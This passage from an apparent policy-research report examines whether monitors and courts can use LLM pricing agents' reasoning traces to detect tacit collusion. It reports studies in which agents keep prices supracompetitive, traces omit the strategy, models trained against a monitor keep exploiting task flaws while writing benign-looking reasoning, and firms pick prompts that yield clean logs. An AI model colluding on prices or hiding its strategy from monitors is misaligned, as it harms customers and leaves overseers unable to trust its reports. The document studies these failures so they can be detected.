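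The judges' question was ambiguous. Under the legal definition of collusion, the right answer was "No" for every trace, because the agents never communicated or agreed on anything. If collusion was measured by Δ, the right answer depended on the version. The judges received only the trace, without a definition of collusion, the Nash price or the price history. A better question would be whether the agent would cut its price if its rival did, because experimenters could check the answer.

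Asking a plainer question, such as how likely a price increase is, may work better. Riemer and colleagues also measured the probability that the first judge assigned to a price increase. It was 49.5 per cent for the most competitive version and 54.4 per cent for the most collusive, and it correlated with the strength of the alteration (r = 0.771, p = 0.042). However, this was the only significant correlation of the 12 they calculated of this kind, so it may be due to chance.

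The judges detected explicit instructions more readily. When unaltered agents were prompted to collude, Δ rose to 0.611, the first judge's average probability rose from 34.3 to 42.0 per cent, and its score rose from 3.42 to 6.35. By the same arithmetic, a flag would now raise a 20 per cent suspicion to about 23 per cent. A softer prompt that recommended cooperation and warned of a "pricing war" raised the probability only to 35.8 per cent. The judge was apparently responding to the instruction rather than the pricing, because the agents with the highest Δ, 0.781, got only 33.7 per cent. An investigator who has the traces will often have the prompt too, and then does not need a judge to infer its contents.

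The experiment has other limits. The pricing model is small, none of the judges was among the strongest models of 2026, and the "Yes" probability measures a judge's reaction before it has reasoned about the trace. The alteration is also artificial. It shows that a model's reasoning text can fail to match its prices when somebody interferes with the model from outside, but not that this happens in an agent a firm would buy.

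The unaltered runs would have made a more natural test. Their Δ averaged 0.442 with a standard deviation of about 0.3, so some were far more profitable than others. Riemer and colleagues do not report whether the judges' scores varied with profitability.

### Monitors in other tasks

Research outside pricing is more favourable to monitors. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations call monitoring a model's reasoning promising but accept that it misses some misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026), Guan and colleagues tested the method on a broad set of tasks and found leading reasoning models fairly monitorable, with overall scores of roughly 0.7 to 0.8. The score is the share of cases a monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that is right 87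 per cent of the time on both would score about 0.75, and one that tosses a coin would score 0.25.

How the influence reaches the model makes a large difference. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, gave seven reasoning models tasks containing an irrelevant detail, such as a remark that one airline had been criticised for its labour practices. In one condition the detail was a casual aside. In the other, the user told the model to act on it and conceal having done so. A monitor based on GPT-5 then read the reasoning, knowing which detail to look for. These are the shares of changed answers, or shifted ratings, in which it detected the influence:

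| Task | Instructed to act on the detail | Casual aside |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices between two options | 62% | 16% |
| Rating essays, job candidates and patients | 68% | 57% |
| Choosing a software library | 94% | 93% |

In a fourth task, the correct answers to the worked examples were all in the same position. For six of the seven models, the monitor detected the pattern's influence in 5 per cent of changed answers, compared with 60 per cent overall when the prompt stated the pattern.

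The pricing judges showed the same difference between instructed and uninstructed behaviour. A model that receives an instruction tends to write about it, even when told not to. Tacit collusion is uninstructed, however, because nobody tells the agent to keep prices high. The agent picks up that tendency from its training or from the tone of its prompt. The software task shows that uninstructed influence can also be easy to see, so results from one task do not necessarily apply to pricing.

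Emmons and colleagues proposed in 2025 that monitoring works when a model must write out its reasoning to do the task, since it can then hardly leave out the important steps. Duzan and Stickland tested this by splitting the irrelevant fact into a chain of smaller facts scattered through the prompt, which the model had to connect in writing before it could act on them. For the everyday choices they could convert this way, the monitor's detection rate rose from 12 to 51 per cent.

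Bürger and colleagues explain that this can happen because a model may need to write in order to reach its answer without needing to write about the factor being monitored. In their medical task, the traces almost never mentioned the influence of the patient's sex. To test whether the model added this factor only at the end, they took reasoning written without the patient's sex and inserted the patient's sex only once the model had settled on an answer. This produced about 7 per cent of the full effect. The rest must have worked through the written reasoning, influencing it in ways that were never stated. They expect monitoring to become reliable only when a model has to devote enough consecutive steps to the factor in question.

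### Whether pricing requires written reasoning

Supracompetitive pricing does not require written reasoning. The Q-learning algorithms in Calvano and colleagues' experiments learned to punish price cuts without producing any text. But they learned this by trial and error over a long training period, whereas a language model has to work out its strategy from a prompt and a price history.

Some parts of collusion probably take several steps of reasoning, such as finding a profitable price in an unfamiliar market or deciding how to respond to a rival's deep price cut and when to stop. Maintaining a collusive price takes much less, because the agent can repeat its last price or copy its rival's, and a modern model can do either without writing anything first. An expectation that the rival would retaliate could influence that choice without appearing in the agent's written reasoning.

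If this is right, an auditor should look first at traces from an agent's first weeks and from just after a rival's price cut or a jump in costs. Traces from calm periods are far more numerous but would contain little evidence, even though customers overpay during those periods.

Experimenters could test whether written reasoning affects an agent's prices by comparing them with the prices it sets when made to answer immediately. In the main experiments by Fish and colleagues, Lee and Park, and Riemer and colleagues, the agents wrote before they priced, so the results do not settle this question. The answer may also change with each generation of models. To make written reasoning necessary in their task, Duzan and Stickland needed chains of 6 links for most models but 15 for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

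Even a good monitor may be unable to tell a court about one particular price. The calculation that Bürger and colleagues use shows why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an experimenter runs an agent many times on the same price history. It charges more than 1.80 in 60 per cent of runs when the history includes an episode in which the rival matched a price cut, and in 45 per cent when the experimenter removes that episode. The share of high prices that depended on the episode is then at least

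R = (0.60 − 0.45) / 0.60 = 0.25

If only 5 per cent of the traces behind those high prices mention the episode as a reason, the traces show at most a fifth of its influence. But the calculation does not identify which high prices the episode caused, since the agent would have charged many of them anyway. Bürger and colleagues therefore make claims only about sets of traces.

### False alarms and misses

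Most false alarms will come from ordinary business language, which competing firms also use. Judges can badly misread such language, as Llama-3.3-70B did when it gave agents pricing at 1.494 an average score of 7.60 out of 10. The prompt may have inflated these scores, because it told the judges they were helping the government detect collusion between two agents. Cooperative-sounding text can also accompany competitive prices, as it did among the sellers in Agrawal and colleagues' auctions who could not message each other.

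Neutral wording causes the opposite error. When a casual remark changed a model's choice in Duzan and Stickland's tests, the trace often cited only relevant factors as reasons for the choice. A pricing agent might similarly write, "1.79 has given steady profits for 20 periods, so I will keep it." If both firms' agents reason like this, prices stay well above the Nash level and no trace mentions a rival. A judge that finds nothing suspicious here may have read the trace correctly, because the agent may have had no view about its rival and therefore no collusive intent.

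A firm can unintentionally make collusion harder to detect from its agent's reasoning. Duzan and Stickland added an instruction that a developer might use to reduce bias, which told the models to base their analysis on practical factors such as price, timing and convenience. The irrelevant remarks changed the models' choices almost as often as before, but detection fell from 16 to 5 per cent. A retailer that tells its agent to discuss only costs, demand and margins, perhaps to keep its logs short, could remove most of what an investigator would look for.

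Readers with more information might make fewer errors of both kinds. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes evaluations that compare monitors who see only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. In pricing, that comparison would show whether reading the traces adds anything to observing the prices. Riemer and colleagues' judges saw only the reasoning, one trace at a time, but a scheme of rewards and punishments unfolds over several periods. One trace may record a rival's price cut, the next three may record a low price, and the fifth may record a return to the old price, so a judge who read any one of them alone would see nothing suspicious.

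Human readers might also do better than the judges. Riemer and colleagues used people only for spot checks, because the seven versions produced about 84,000 traces, many of them thousands of words long. Reading them all at six minutes each would take one person 8,400 hours. An investigator would more likely read the 40 or so traces around a single price cut, in order, with both firms' prices alongside. The experiment does not show how well that would work.

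## Whether monitoring leads agents to conceal their strategy

The agents in the judging experiment had no reason to write with an auditor in mind. Routine monitoring could change that in three ways. An agent that learns from its prompt that it is being monitored may change what it writes during a run. A developer may reward a model in training for text that passes a monitor, and the model may learn to pass while still pricing the same way. Or a firm may test several prompts and models and keep one that produces high profits and logs with no sign of collusion, without any training and without the model hiding anything.

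Researchers have tested announced monitoring on pricing agents, but have studied training pressure only on other tasks. No one seems to have studied selection by firms directly, though published results show how much scope firms have for it.

### Telling agents that somebody is watching

Riemer and colleagues warned their small DeepSeek agents, in a sentence added to the prompt, that the government was monitoring their behaviour, their thoughts, or both, to make sure they were not colluding with competitors. The agents faced no penalty for high prices or suspicious traces. The researchers ran each version of the prompt 20 times. The last two columns give the small DeepSeek judge's probability of "Yes" and its score, as in the judging experiment.

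| Warning | Average price | Δ with 95% interval | Judge's probability | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.669 | 0.442 ± 0.136 | 34.3% | 3.42 |
| Behaviour | 1.619 | 0.278 ± 0.179 | 34.3% | 3.42 |
| Thoughts | 1.716 | 0.439 ± 0.232 | 35.0% | 3.44 |
| Both | 1.566 | 0.278 ± 0.148 | 34.5% | 3.42 |

Δ was 0.164 lower with the warning about behaviour and almost unchanged with the warning about thoughts. But Δ varied so much between runs that the fall could be due to chance. If the runs are independent, the 95 per cent interval for the fall is about −0.06 to 0.39. Comparing the two versions that mention behaviour with the two that do not narrows it only to −0.02 to 0.34. The drop in price to 1.566 with both warnings seems better supported, but Riemer and colleagues report two different intervals for the default price, ±0.070 and ±0.116, and the drop is statistically significant only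 with the narrower one.

The effect also did not appear under other prompts. With the softer prompt that recommended cooperation, Δ was 0.323 without a warning and 0.372 with the warning about behaviour. With explicit instructions to collude, Δ was 0.611 without a warning and 0.599 with the same warning.

If the warnings had led agents to conceal their strategy, their traces should have looked less collusive while their prices stayed high. The default agents' scores hardly changed, but this is weak evidence because the judge's scores had failed to reflect large differences in Δ between agents that received no warning. The agents explicitly instructed to collude provide a better test, because their traces averaged 6.35 without a warning, high enough that self-censorship should have lowered the score. They averaged 6.37 when warned that the government was monitoring their thoughts and 6.57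 with both warnings, so they apparently kept writing about collusion as before.

When agents with the softer prompt received the warning about thoughts, Δ rose from 0.323 to 0.621, while the judge's score moved only from 3.82 to 3.86. The rise in Δ would remain significant after a correction for the experiment's nine comparisons. Riemer and colleagues take it as initial evidence that an agent's behaviour and its text can diverge. However, it does not look much like concealment, because the text was no cleaner than before, and the experiment does not explain why a warning about thoughts should raise prices. With both warnings, Δ was back at 0.318.

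A model this small may be unable to censor its own reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes a test of this ability on 13 reasoning models. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks pairs a problem with an instruction about the reasoning text, such as to avoid certain words. No frontier model complied more than 15.4 per cent of the time, and models often wrote that they were failing to comply but kept failing. Telling them that their reasoning was being monitored raised compliance slightly. An agent that cannot follow such instructions probably cannot keep its strategy out of its trace, though OpenAI cautions that the test is only a proxy for evading a monitor unprompted.

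Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning text, and models had less control the longer they reasoned. Newer pricing agents may be better at controlling theirs, because GPT-6 Astra writes shorter traces and Mythos 5.1 can control its thinking text.

Warnings are also a weak way to lower prices. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated Fish and colleagues' experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. A regulator's warning in the prompt reduced supracompetitive pricing but did not end it. Subtracting expected damages from the agents' profits, a scheme based on Harrington's work on cartel fines, brought prices close to the Nash level in runs with the profit prompt. Riemer and colleagues' agents barely responded to fines (Δ was 0.393 with fines), but those fines took only about 4 per cent of profit. A penalty based on price also gives an agent no reason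 to change what it writes.

### When the overseer intervenes

In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Meiri Anto and Juan Vazquez went beyond warnings and put an overseer into a two-firm pricing game. In one mode the overseer only logged what happened, in another it could have the agent revise its price once, and in the strictest it could veto the price. The agents were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-Chat V3 and GPT-5.4 mini.

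No intervention mode worked best for every model. A veto brought Sonnet 4 to the competitive benchmark, revision took DeepSeek past it, and GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed supracompetitive under every intervention. Anto and Vazquez explain the differences by each agent's "theory of the rule", which they infer from how its notes treat the intervention. DeepSeek's notes treated the price cap as a target to overshoot, while GPT-5.4 mini's treated it as a limit to stay just under. Sonnet 4's notes presented the intervention as its own discovery about the market, so someone who read only those notes would probably attribute its competitive price to market conditions rather than to the veto.

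Anto and Vazquez name two ways an agent's text can fail to reveal its strategy. Cosmetic compliance occurs when the agent's public justification hides strategy that its private notes contain, and reasoning-channel monitorability failure occurs when the notes themselves do not show it.

Suppose an agent holds its price at 1.79, just below a cap of 1.80. It publicly attributes the price to steady demand, but in its notes it plans to stay just under the cap because its rival will probably do the same. An investigator who obtains the notes learns the strategy, and the mismatch is also useful evidence, much as internal emails are when they contradict a press release. But if the agent mentions only steady demand in its notes too, no other document will reveal the strategy, and the investigator has to test how the agent sets prices.

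Neither failure proves that the agent meant to deceive anyone. A public justification may be bland because it is meant to reassure a customer, and an unmonitored agent might write one just as bland. An agent's notes may omit its strategy because the agent never put the strategy into words. Asking an agent directly seems worthwhile, since the disclosure field was clearer than either text, but someone could later easily train or prompt an agent to give innocent-looking answers in such a field.

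### Why penalising the words can leave the behaviour

Training can have a more lasting effect than a warning because it changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI were the first to show what can happen when the reward also depends on the trace. They penalised bad reasoning. According to the summary in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), the models kept exploiting flaws in their tasks while their traces looked benign.

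The reason can be seen in the rewards. Suppose a developer trains a pricing agent on its profit in the two-firm game and subtracts a penalty whenever a monitor flags its trace. If the rival does the same as the agent, the rewards are:

| Conduct and trace | No penalty | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash price, trace not flagged | 22.30 | 22.30 | 22.30 |
| Monopoly price, trace flagged | 33.75 | 28.75 | 18.75 |
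| Monopoly price, trace not flagged | 33.75 | 33.75 | 33.75 |

A penalty of 15 makes open collusion less rewarding than competition. But a monopoly price with an innocent-looking trace earns the most no matter how large the penalty is, because the penalty applies only to what the agent writes. The penalty would change the price only if keeping the price high required the agent to write something that the monitor flags.

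Training mostly reinforces what a model already tries. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained small pricing agents against a rival that kept undercutting them. A price war would have deterred the rival and raised the agents' profits, but none of them learned to wage one unaided. In the nine main runs, each agent tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a price cut.

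A pricing agent would produce an innocent-looking trace much more easily. When Tran and Yu gave GPT-5.2 the prompt from Fish and colleagues' experiments, the model wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses, so more than half already lacked the language that a monitor would most likely look for.

### Traces that degrade without a monitor

Traces can be uninformative even when the monitor is kept out of training. Anwar and colleagues trained small Qwen models on three tasks, each with a flaw the models could exploit. The coding task revealed two of its three tests, the maths task accepted any negative number as correct, and the third task, translating theorems into formal language, checked only that the result compiled. In the maths and translation tasks, a monitor's accuracy fell sharply even though the reward depended only on the output.

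Adding a reward for passing the monitor further reduced the monitor's accuracy on all three tasks. The reward seemed to work for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, when the coding model exploited the flaw less, but the model then learned to fool the monitor and went back to exploiting the flaw.

Another model judged the traces almost perfectly readable under every reward. In two tasks, it rated them more complete after training against the monitor than after training on the task alone (1.67 versus 0.81 out of 4 in coding, and 3.27 versus 2.13 in maths). A thorough-looking trace therefore does not rule out that the developer trained the model against a monitor. The experiments do not show how often this happens in practice, since Anwar and colleagues made some of the flaws easy to find by giving the coding model examples of cheating before its training and putting hints in the maths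 prompt.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, looked more closely at one cause, a reward that doesn't match the stated task. They trained pairs of models on identical prompts, rewarding one model for the stated task and the other for something else, such as exceeding a word limit in the prompt. When models with the mismatched reward cheated, a monitor flagged only 18 per cent of the responses on average. In their traces, the models mostly discussed keeping to the word limit, even when their output was three times too long. Yan and Hewitt explain that a model reasons mainly about what its prompt contains, while training pushes its output towards whatever earns the reward.

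If they are right, a firm's compliance instructions could make its agent's reasoning harder to interpret. An agent prompted to seek long-run profit and trained with a reward for profit has no mismatch between its instructions and its training. But if the firm adds an instruction to compete independently and still rewards only profit, the trace might discuss independent competition while the agent sets prices to increase profit.

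A developer might instead apply the monitor only to the output, as OpenAI proposed in 2025. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this can fail too. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may start to produce safe-looking reasoning as well. Training can also reinforce such reasoning directly, because safe-looking outputs are more likely to follow it. A pricing agent's output may include a justification for its manager. If a firm penalised every justification that mentioned a rival, the private traces might stop mentioning rivals too.

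Training on documents about monitoring may be enough to teach a model to conceal its strategy. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites a 2026 study by Haskins and colleagues in which models fine-tuned only on descriptions of a monitor learned to leave their misbehaviour out of their traces. A published list of phrases that auditors search for could enter a model's training data, as antitrust cases and research may already have done.

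### Whether these results apply to pricing

No published study appears to have trained a pricing agent against a trace monitor. Tran and Yu rewarded their agents only for profit. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes agents fine-tuned on economic and moral preferences and then tested in a pricing duopoly, but the training did not target their traces. Extending the findings from coding and mathematics to pricing is therefore an inference.

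Monitoring may plausibly lead pricing agents to conceal their strategy, because penalizing what they write does not reduce the profit from high prices. Leaving the strategy out of a reasoning trace may be easier in pricing than in coding. Cheating on a coding test contradicts the task, so a trace that mentions it stands out, whereas a pricing agent can justify a steady high price by pointing to past profits. However, a coding model can cheat alone, while a collusive price is profitable only if the rival also keeps its price high. When Tran and Yu trained their smallest agents against copies of themselves, prices settled near the Nash level, so these agents had no collusion to conceal.

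### When training on traces appears safe

Some training makes traces more useful. Anwar and colleagues tested a reward for the connection between a trace and its output, which needs no verdict from a monitor. The model writes several traces for the same prompt, and each one earns

log(probability of its output after this trace / average probability of that output over all the traces)

Suppose a pricing agent writes 16 traces for one price history and charges 1.90 after one of them. The probability of that price is 0.6 after that trace and 0.3 on average over all 16, so the reward is log(0.6 / 0.3) ≈ 0.69. If 1.90 were equally likely after every trace, the reward would be 0, because the trace would not help predict the price.

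With this reward added, the monitor stayed accurate in the coding and maths tasks even though the models were also rewarded for passing it. The coding model stopped cheating and the maths model never started. In the translation task, cheating became less common but did not disappear.

In the follow-up *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) repaired a coding model that had already learned to fool its monitor. Before the repair, the model cheated in 86 per cent of its solutions and the monitor caught 1.4 per cent of the cheating. Afterwards, the model cheated in 27 per cent of its solutions and the monitor caught only 37 per cent of the cheating. The monitor also wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of the solutions without cheating.

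The follow-up also suggests conditions for training on traces safely. The model should get no feedback from a monitor, since that would give it a specific monitor to evade. Training should concentrate on the least informative traces, because traces can become more informative on average while the worst ones stay opaque. Training should also limit how much it changes the outputs that follow a given trace, so that the model cannot easily give its words private meanings. Even under these conditions, according to the follow-up, no training objective can guarantee that a model will not learn to manipulate its traces.

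In pricing, the method would be least useful when collusion is stable, because an agent that charges 1.90 after every trace receives a reward of about 0, whatever it writes. A more basic problem is that the method connects the trace to the price, which an investigator already knows. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether their analysis applies when a monitor is looking for a property of the model's computation instead of its output, and an agent's reason for a price is a property of its computation.

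The repair can also work by changing the model's behavior instead of getting it to reveal what it was doing before. A repaired pricing agent might then write clear traces about a new strategy, but a court would not learn from them why the old agent kept its price high.

Another option is to reward traces that lead a monitor to the correct verdict, guilty or innocent. Anwar and colleagues used such a reward as a benchmark because their tasks had known correct answers. In pricing, someone would first have to establish by other means which agents were colluding.

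### Who decides whether a verdict feeds back

The risk that monitoring will lead an agent to conceal its strategy begins when someone feeds the verdict on its trace back to the model. Reading a trace after the fact does not change the model that wrote it. But a developer, or a firm that fine-tunes a model for its own use, can use the verdict as a reward in training. An overseer also gives the agent feedback when it explains a veto, and the agent can take that explanation into account when it next sets a price.

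For most commercial models, the developer decides whether to train on reasoning traces, and the firm that uses the model cannot check what the developer did. OpenAI has committed not to train directly on the traces of its frontier reasoning models, but it disclosed that it had accidentally graded traces while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's analysis and mostly agreed with it (*A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*).

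Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of traces to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training, and that the error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

These incidents suggest that limited exposure does not obviously ruin traces, but courts and firms would not have known about the incidents if the developers had not disclosed them. GPT-5.4 mini is also the model whose prices stayed supracompetitive under all of Anto and Vazquez's interventions. No evidence connects this result to the accidental grading, but an expert who relied on the model's notes in court would have to address the possible connection.

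Competition authorities can indirectly influence whether developers train models on their reasoning traces. If authorities penalise firms for suspicious sentences in traces, firms will want models that do not write them, and developers will have a commercial reason to train on traces. This incentive is weaker if authorities use traces only to decide which agents to test and base any penalty on prices.

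### Choosing agents with clean logs

A firm can get high prices and less incriminating logs without training the model. In Riemer and colleagues' trials, the agents with the softer prompt and the warning about monitored thoughts earned about as much as those explicitly told to collude, but the judge scored their traces 3.86 rather than 6.35. A firm that tried both prompts could choose the softer one and earn about the same profit.

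Firms can choose among prompts that lead to very different results. In Garra's replication, 76 per cent of runs with the profit prompt finished above the Nash price, compared with 29 per cent of runs with the sales prompt. Wording can also change what agents write without changing their prices. This happened when Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer earlier profit, and the agents' notes mentioned price wars more often. A firm that removed such an instruction would have avoided many of those mentions with no effect on its prices.

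Models also differ in how often they write about price wars and, as Lee and Park found, in how well their text matches their pricing. In Tran and Yu's pricing experiments, the open-weight agents, whose parameters are public, mentioned price wars or retaliation in at most 16 per cent of responses, far less often than GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 was also the only agent that retaliated against price cuts, so a firm that replaced it with one of the others would have changed its pricing as well as its logs. A firm can hide its strategy by switching models only if the new model writes different text but prices the same way.

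When firms do select in this way, a clean log loses its value as evidence of innocence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor flags 60 per cent of collusive agents and 10 per cent of competitive ones, and that firms use the first agent they try. An investigator who puts the chance of collusion at 20 per cent, or odds of 0.25, would then find a clean log mildly reassuring:

0.25 × (0.40 / 0.90) = 0.11

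0.11 / 1.11 ≈ 0.10

A clean log lowers the investigator's estimate of the chance of collusion from 20 to 10 per cent. Suppose, however, that each firm with a collusive agent had tried ten equally profitable versions and kept one with a clean log. If the monitor flags each version independently with probability 0.6, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.994. Almost every collusive agent in use would then have a clean log, so finding one would no longer lower the investigator's suspicion.

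This can happen without anyone at the firm intending it. The compliance team might reject any version whose trial logs mention price wars, while the sales team picks the most profitable of those that remain. Just by doing their jobs, the two teams would select for agents that keep prices high without writing about it. An instruction to discuss only practical factors, like the one that reduced detection in Duzan and Stickland's tests, could survive this process just because it produces tidy logs.

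Trying out a few prompts puts much less pressure on an agent than training does, and the results may not last. OpenAI used an automated search to find prompts that gave models more control over their reasoning text, but the gains carried over poorly to new types of instruction. Similarly, a pricing prompt that produces clean logs in a quiet trial might stop doing so when a rival first cuts prices sharply, which is another reason to read the traces from that week. Investigators should also ask which prompts the firm tested and rejected, and why, because records of those decisions, if they survive, show choices that people made.

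## Obtaining reasoning traces and proving them in a case

A trace can help a court only if someone kept it and can read it. A hotel might buy its pricing agent from a software vendor that accesses a developer's model through a cloud company such as Amazon. Four companies then handle the trace, and the hotel may have the least useful copy, even though it charges the price.

### Who holds the trace

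Anthropic and OpenAI do not give customers their models' raw reasoning. According to Anthropic's programming guide *Thinking*, customers can get at most a summary, written by a different model. For Claude models newer than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, customers get the summary only if they request it, as with OpenAI's models. Whoever runs an open-weight model can read all of its reasoning. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks people who run that open-weight model to return the raw reasoning unless a request excludes it.

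| Model | What the customer gets | Developer's default retention |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, run by Anthropic | Encrypted reasoning; summary on request | At least 30 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, run by OpenAI | Encrypted reasoning if OpenAI does not store the response; summary on request | About 30 days |
| gpt-oss, run by the firm or its vendor | Readable reasoning | None; the operator decides |

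The customer's software sends the encrypted copy back with the next request, and the developer's servers decrypt it so that the model can continue its earlier reasoning. A firm can therefore hold the full reasoning behind a price for years without being able to read it, and investigators who seize the firm's logs would need the developer's help to decrypt it.

They could not avoid this problem by loading the encrypted text into their own account, because OpenAI discards reasoning that comes from another organisation. From GPT-6.2 onwards, it also discards reasoning if someone has edited the conversation before it. This would hamper experiments like Fish and colleagues' implantation on any agent that carries its reasoning forward, since an expert who reworded one early note would lose the reasoning after it.

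The plans file is easier to obtain because the firm's or vendor's own software has to store it in readable form for the agent to use in the next period. The same software usually has the prompt, the price history and the price. A firm may find it hard to get more than this. Anthropic warns that its newer models might refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer, so a form with a space for "observations and thoughts", like the one Fish and colleagues used, might not work on them.

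### How long the copies last

OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse, which can include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days unless the law requires longer. Approved customers can choose zero data retention, which keeps their content out of those logs. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models* policy, the company keeps "prompts and model completions" from its most capable models for at least 30 days, then deletes them automatically unless there is a safety investigation or a legal duty to keep them. The policy does not mention raw reasoning separately, so a lawyer would have to ask whether Anthropic keeps it.

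Business customers have been pushing for shorter retention. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing a way to monitor its most advanced models for misuse without retaining customers' data. Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that two weeks later Anthropic began to relax its retention requirement, after companies complained that it kept them from using its best models with sensitive information. Anthropic now temporarily offers some customers zero retention and plans to let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. A cloud company may also offer zero retention. AWS's *Data retention* describes a mode in which Amazon neither stores requests and responses nor shares them with the model's developer.

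These customers wanted to protect confidential data, and nothing suggests they were thinking of antitrust, but the effect on a pricing case is the same as if they had been. American law gives private plaintiffs four years to sue for antitrust damages, but a copy kept for 30 days will usually be gone before anyone suspects collusion. Unless the developer has a reason to keep its copy, a case will depend on what the firm or its vendor saved.

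### How authorities and plaintiffs can demand it

In an American civil case, the plaintiff can request relevant documents in the defendant's "possession, custody, or control" and subpoena the vendor and the developer. The request must be proportional to the needs of the case. An agent that reprices 1,000 products every hour writes 24,000 traces a day, so the parties would probably agree on a sample.

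The Justice Department can demand documents before it files a civil suit, and a grand jury can subpoena them in a criminal investigation. A company can't refuse by claiming a right against self-incrimination, because American law gives that right only to individuals. Glad is optimistic about what investigators will find, saying that the paper trail "multiplies" when collusion moves into software and that every query to a pricing model leaves a log. But with the current default settings, that log may contain the question and the price but no readable reasoning.

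Insiders also have a financial reason to come forward. In January 2026 the department paid its first whistleblower reward, $1 million, for information about bid-rigging in online car auctions. A vendor's engineer could tell investigators that readable traces exist and which company has them, before anyone deletes them.

European authorities can obtain evidence without filing a lawsuit. Under Regulation 1/2003, the European Commission can order a firm to supply information, enter its premises unannounced, copy business records in any medium and ask staff to explain them. In *Orkem* (1989), the Court of Justice held that a firm need not admit an infringement but must hand over existing documents, even incriminating ones. The CMA has similar powers under the UK's Competition Act 1998. Unannounced inspections suit traces well because inspectors can copy them before they are due to be deleted.

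The EU's AI Act does little to ensure that pricing agents' reasoning traces are recorded and kept. It requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and the companies that supply and use them to keep the logs for at least six months. But its list of high-risk uses includes pricing only for life and health insurance, so an agent that prices hotel rooms or groceries is not covered. Even for high-risk systems, the Act does not specifically require the logs to include reasoning traces.

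### Duties to preserve it

American companies have no general duty to keep traces until they should reasonably anticipate litigation. From then on, they must suspend routine deletion of relevant material. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a party carelessly loses irreplaceable electronic information, the judge may order measures to cure the harm to the other side. The judge may tell the jury to presume that the information was unfavourable, or decide the case against the party that lost it, only if that party intended to deprive its opponent of the information. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is also a crime. In the UK, anyone who knows or suspects that the CMA is investigating a suspected cartel, or is likely to, must preserve relevant documents.

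The closest precedent concerns Google's internal chats, which Google deleted after 24 hours unless an employee switched the history on. It left that choice to employees even after litigation had begun. In 2023 a federal judge in California found that Google had failed in its duty to preserve evidence, and the jury in the Epic Games antitrust case was later told that it could infer that the lost chats were unfavourable to Google. A pricing agent with summaries switched off resembles a chat with its history off, but a court might treat it differently because the summaries were never created, and parties do not normally have to create documents for their opponents. The agent's raw reasoning did exist, but on the developer's servers.

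Courts can override a developer's deletion schedule. In May 2025 the magistrate judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted until September, and the court later required OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million anonymised conversations. OpenAI said that the order did not affect business customers with zero retention, because it did not store their data. A plaintiff who suspects collusion should therefore ask the developer at once to preserve any reasoning traces, though the developer may have already deleted them or never stored them.

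### Privilege

A firm would have a weak claim to privilege over a pricing agent's traces, because they are ordinary business records and no lawyer takes part in writing them. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff refused to protect documents about defence strategy that a defendant had made with Claude on his own initiative. A firm's claim over routine notes about prices would be much weaker than that defendant's. It would have a better claim over traces from tests that its lawyers commissioned to prepare for litigation.

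Experts who use AI to read traces create further records. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, in which a magistrate judge ordered the plaintiff to produce its expert's AI prompts because they were part of her method. The order is on hold while a district judge reviews it. In a Texas case, an expert for 3M produced about 350 pages of ChatGPT history during his deposition, including a request to show how 3M was "0% at fault". An antitrust expert who asks a model to find signs of collusion in 10,000 traces should expect the other side to read the wording of that request.

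### Admitting it in an American court

The party offering a trace must first authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party says it is, for example the text this agent wrote before setting the price on 3 March. This is a low bar. Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9) allows proof that a system "produces an accurate result", and Rule 902(13) allows a qualified person to certify electronic records in writing instead of testifying. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* recounts critics' argument that the phrase about accuracy confuses authentication with reliability. The confusion could be serious in a pricing case, because a log can reproduce exactly what the agent wrote even if the agent's explanation is false.

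A summary of a reasoning trace needs further evidence connecting it to the pricing decision, because the model that wrote the summary did not set the price. The developer would have to explain how its summariser works and what it leaves out.

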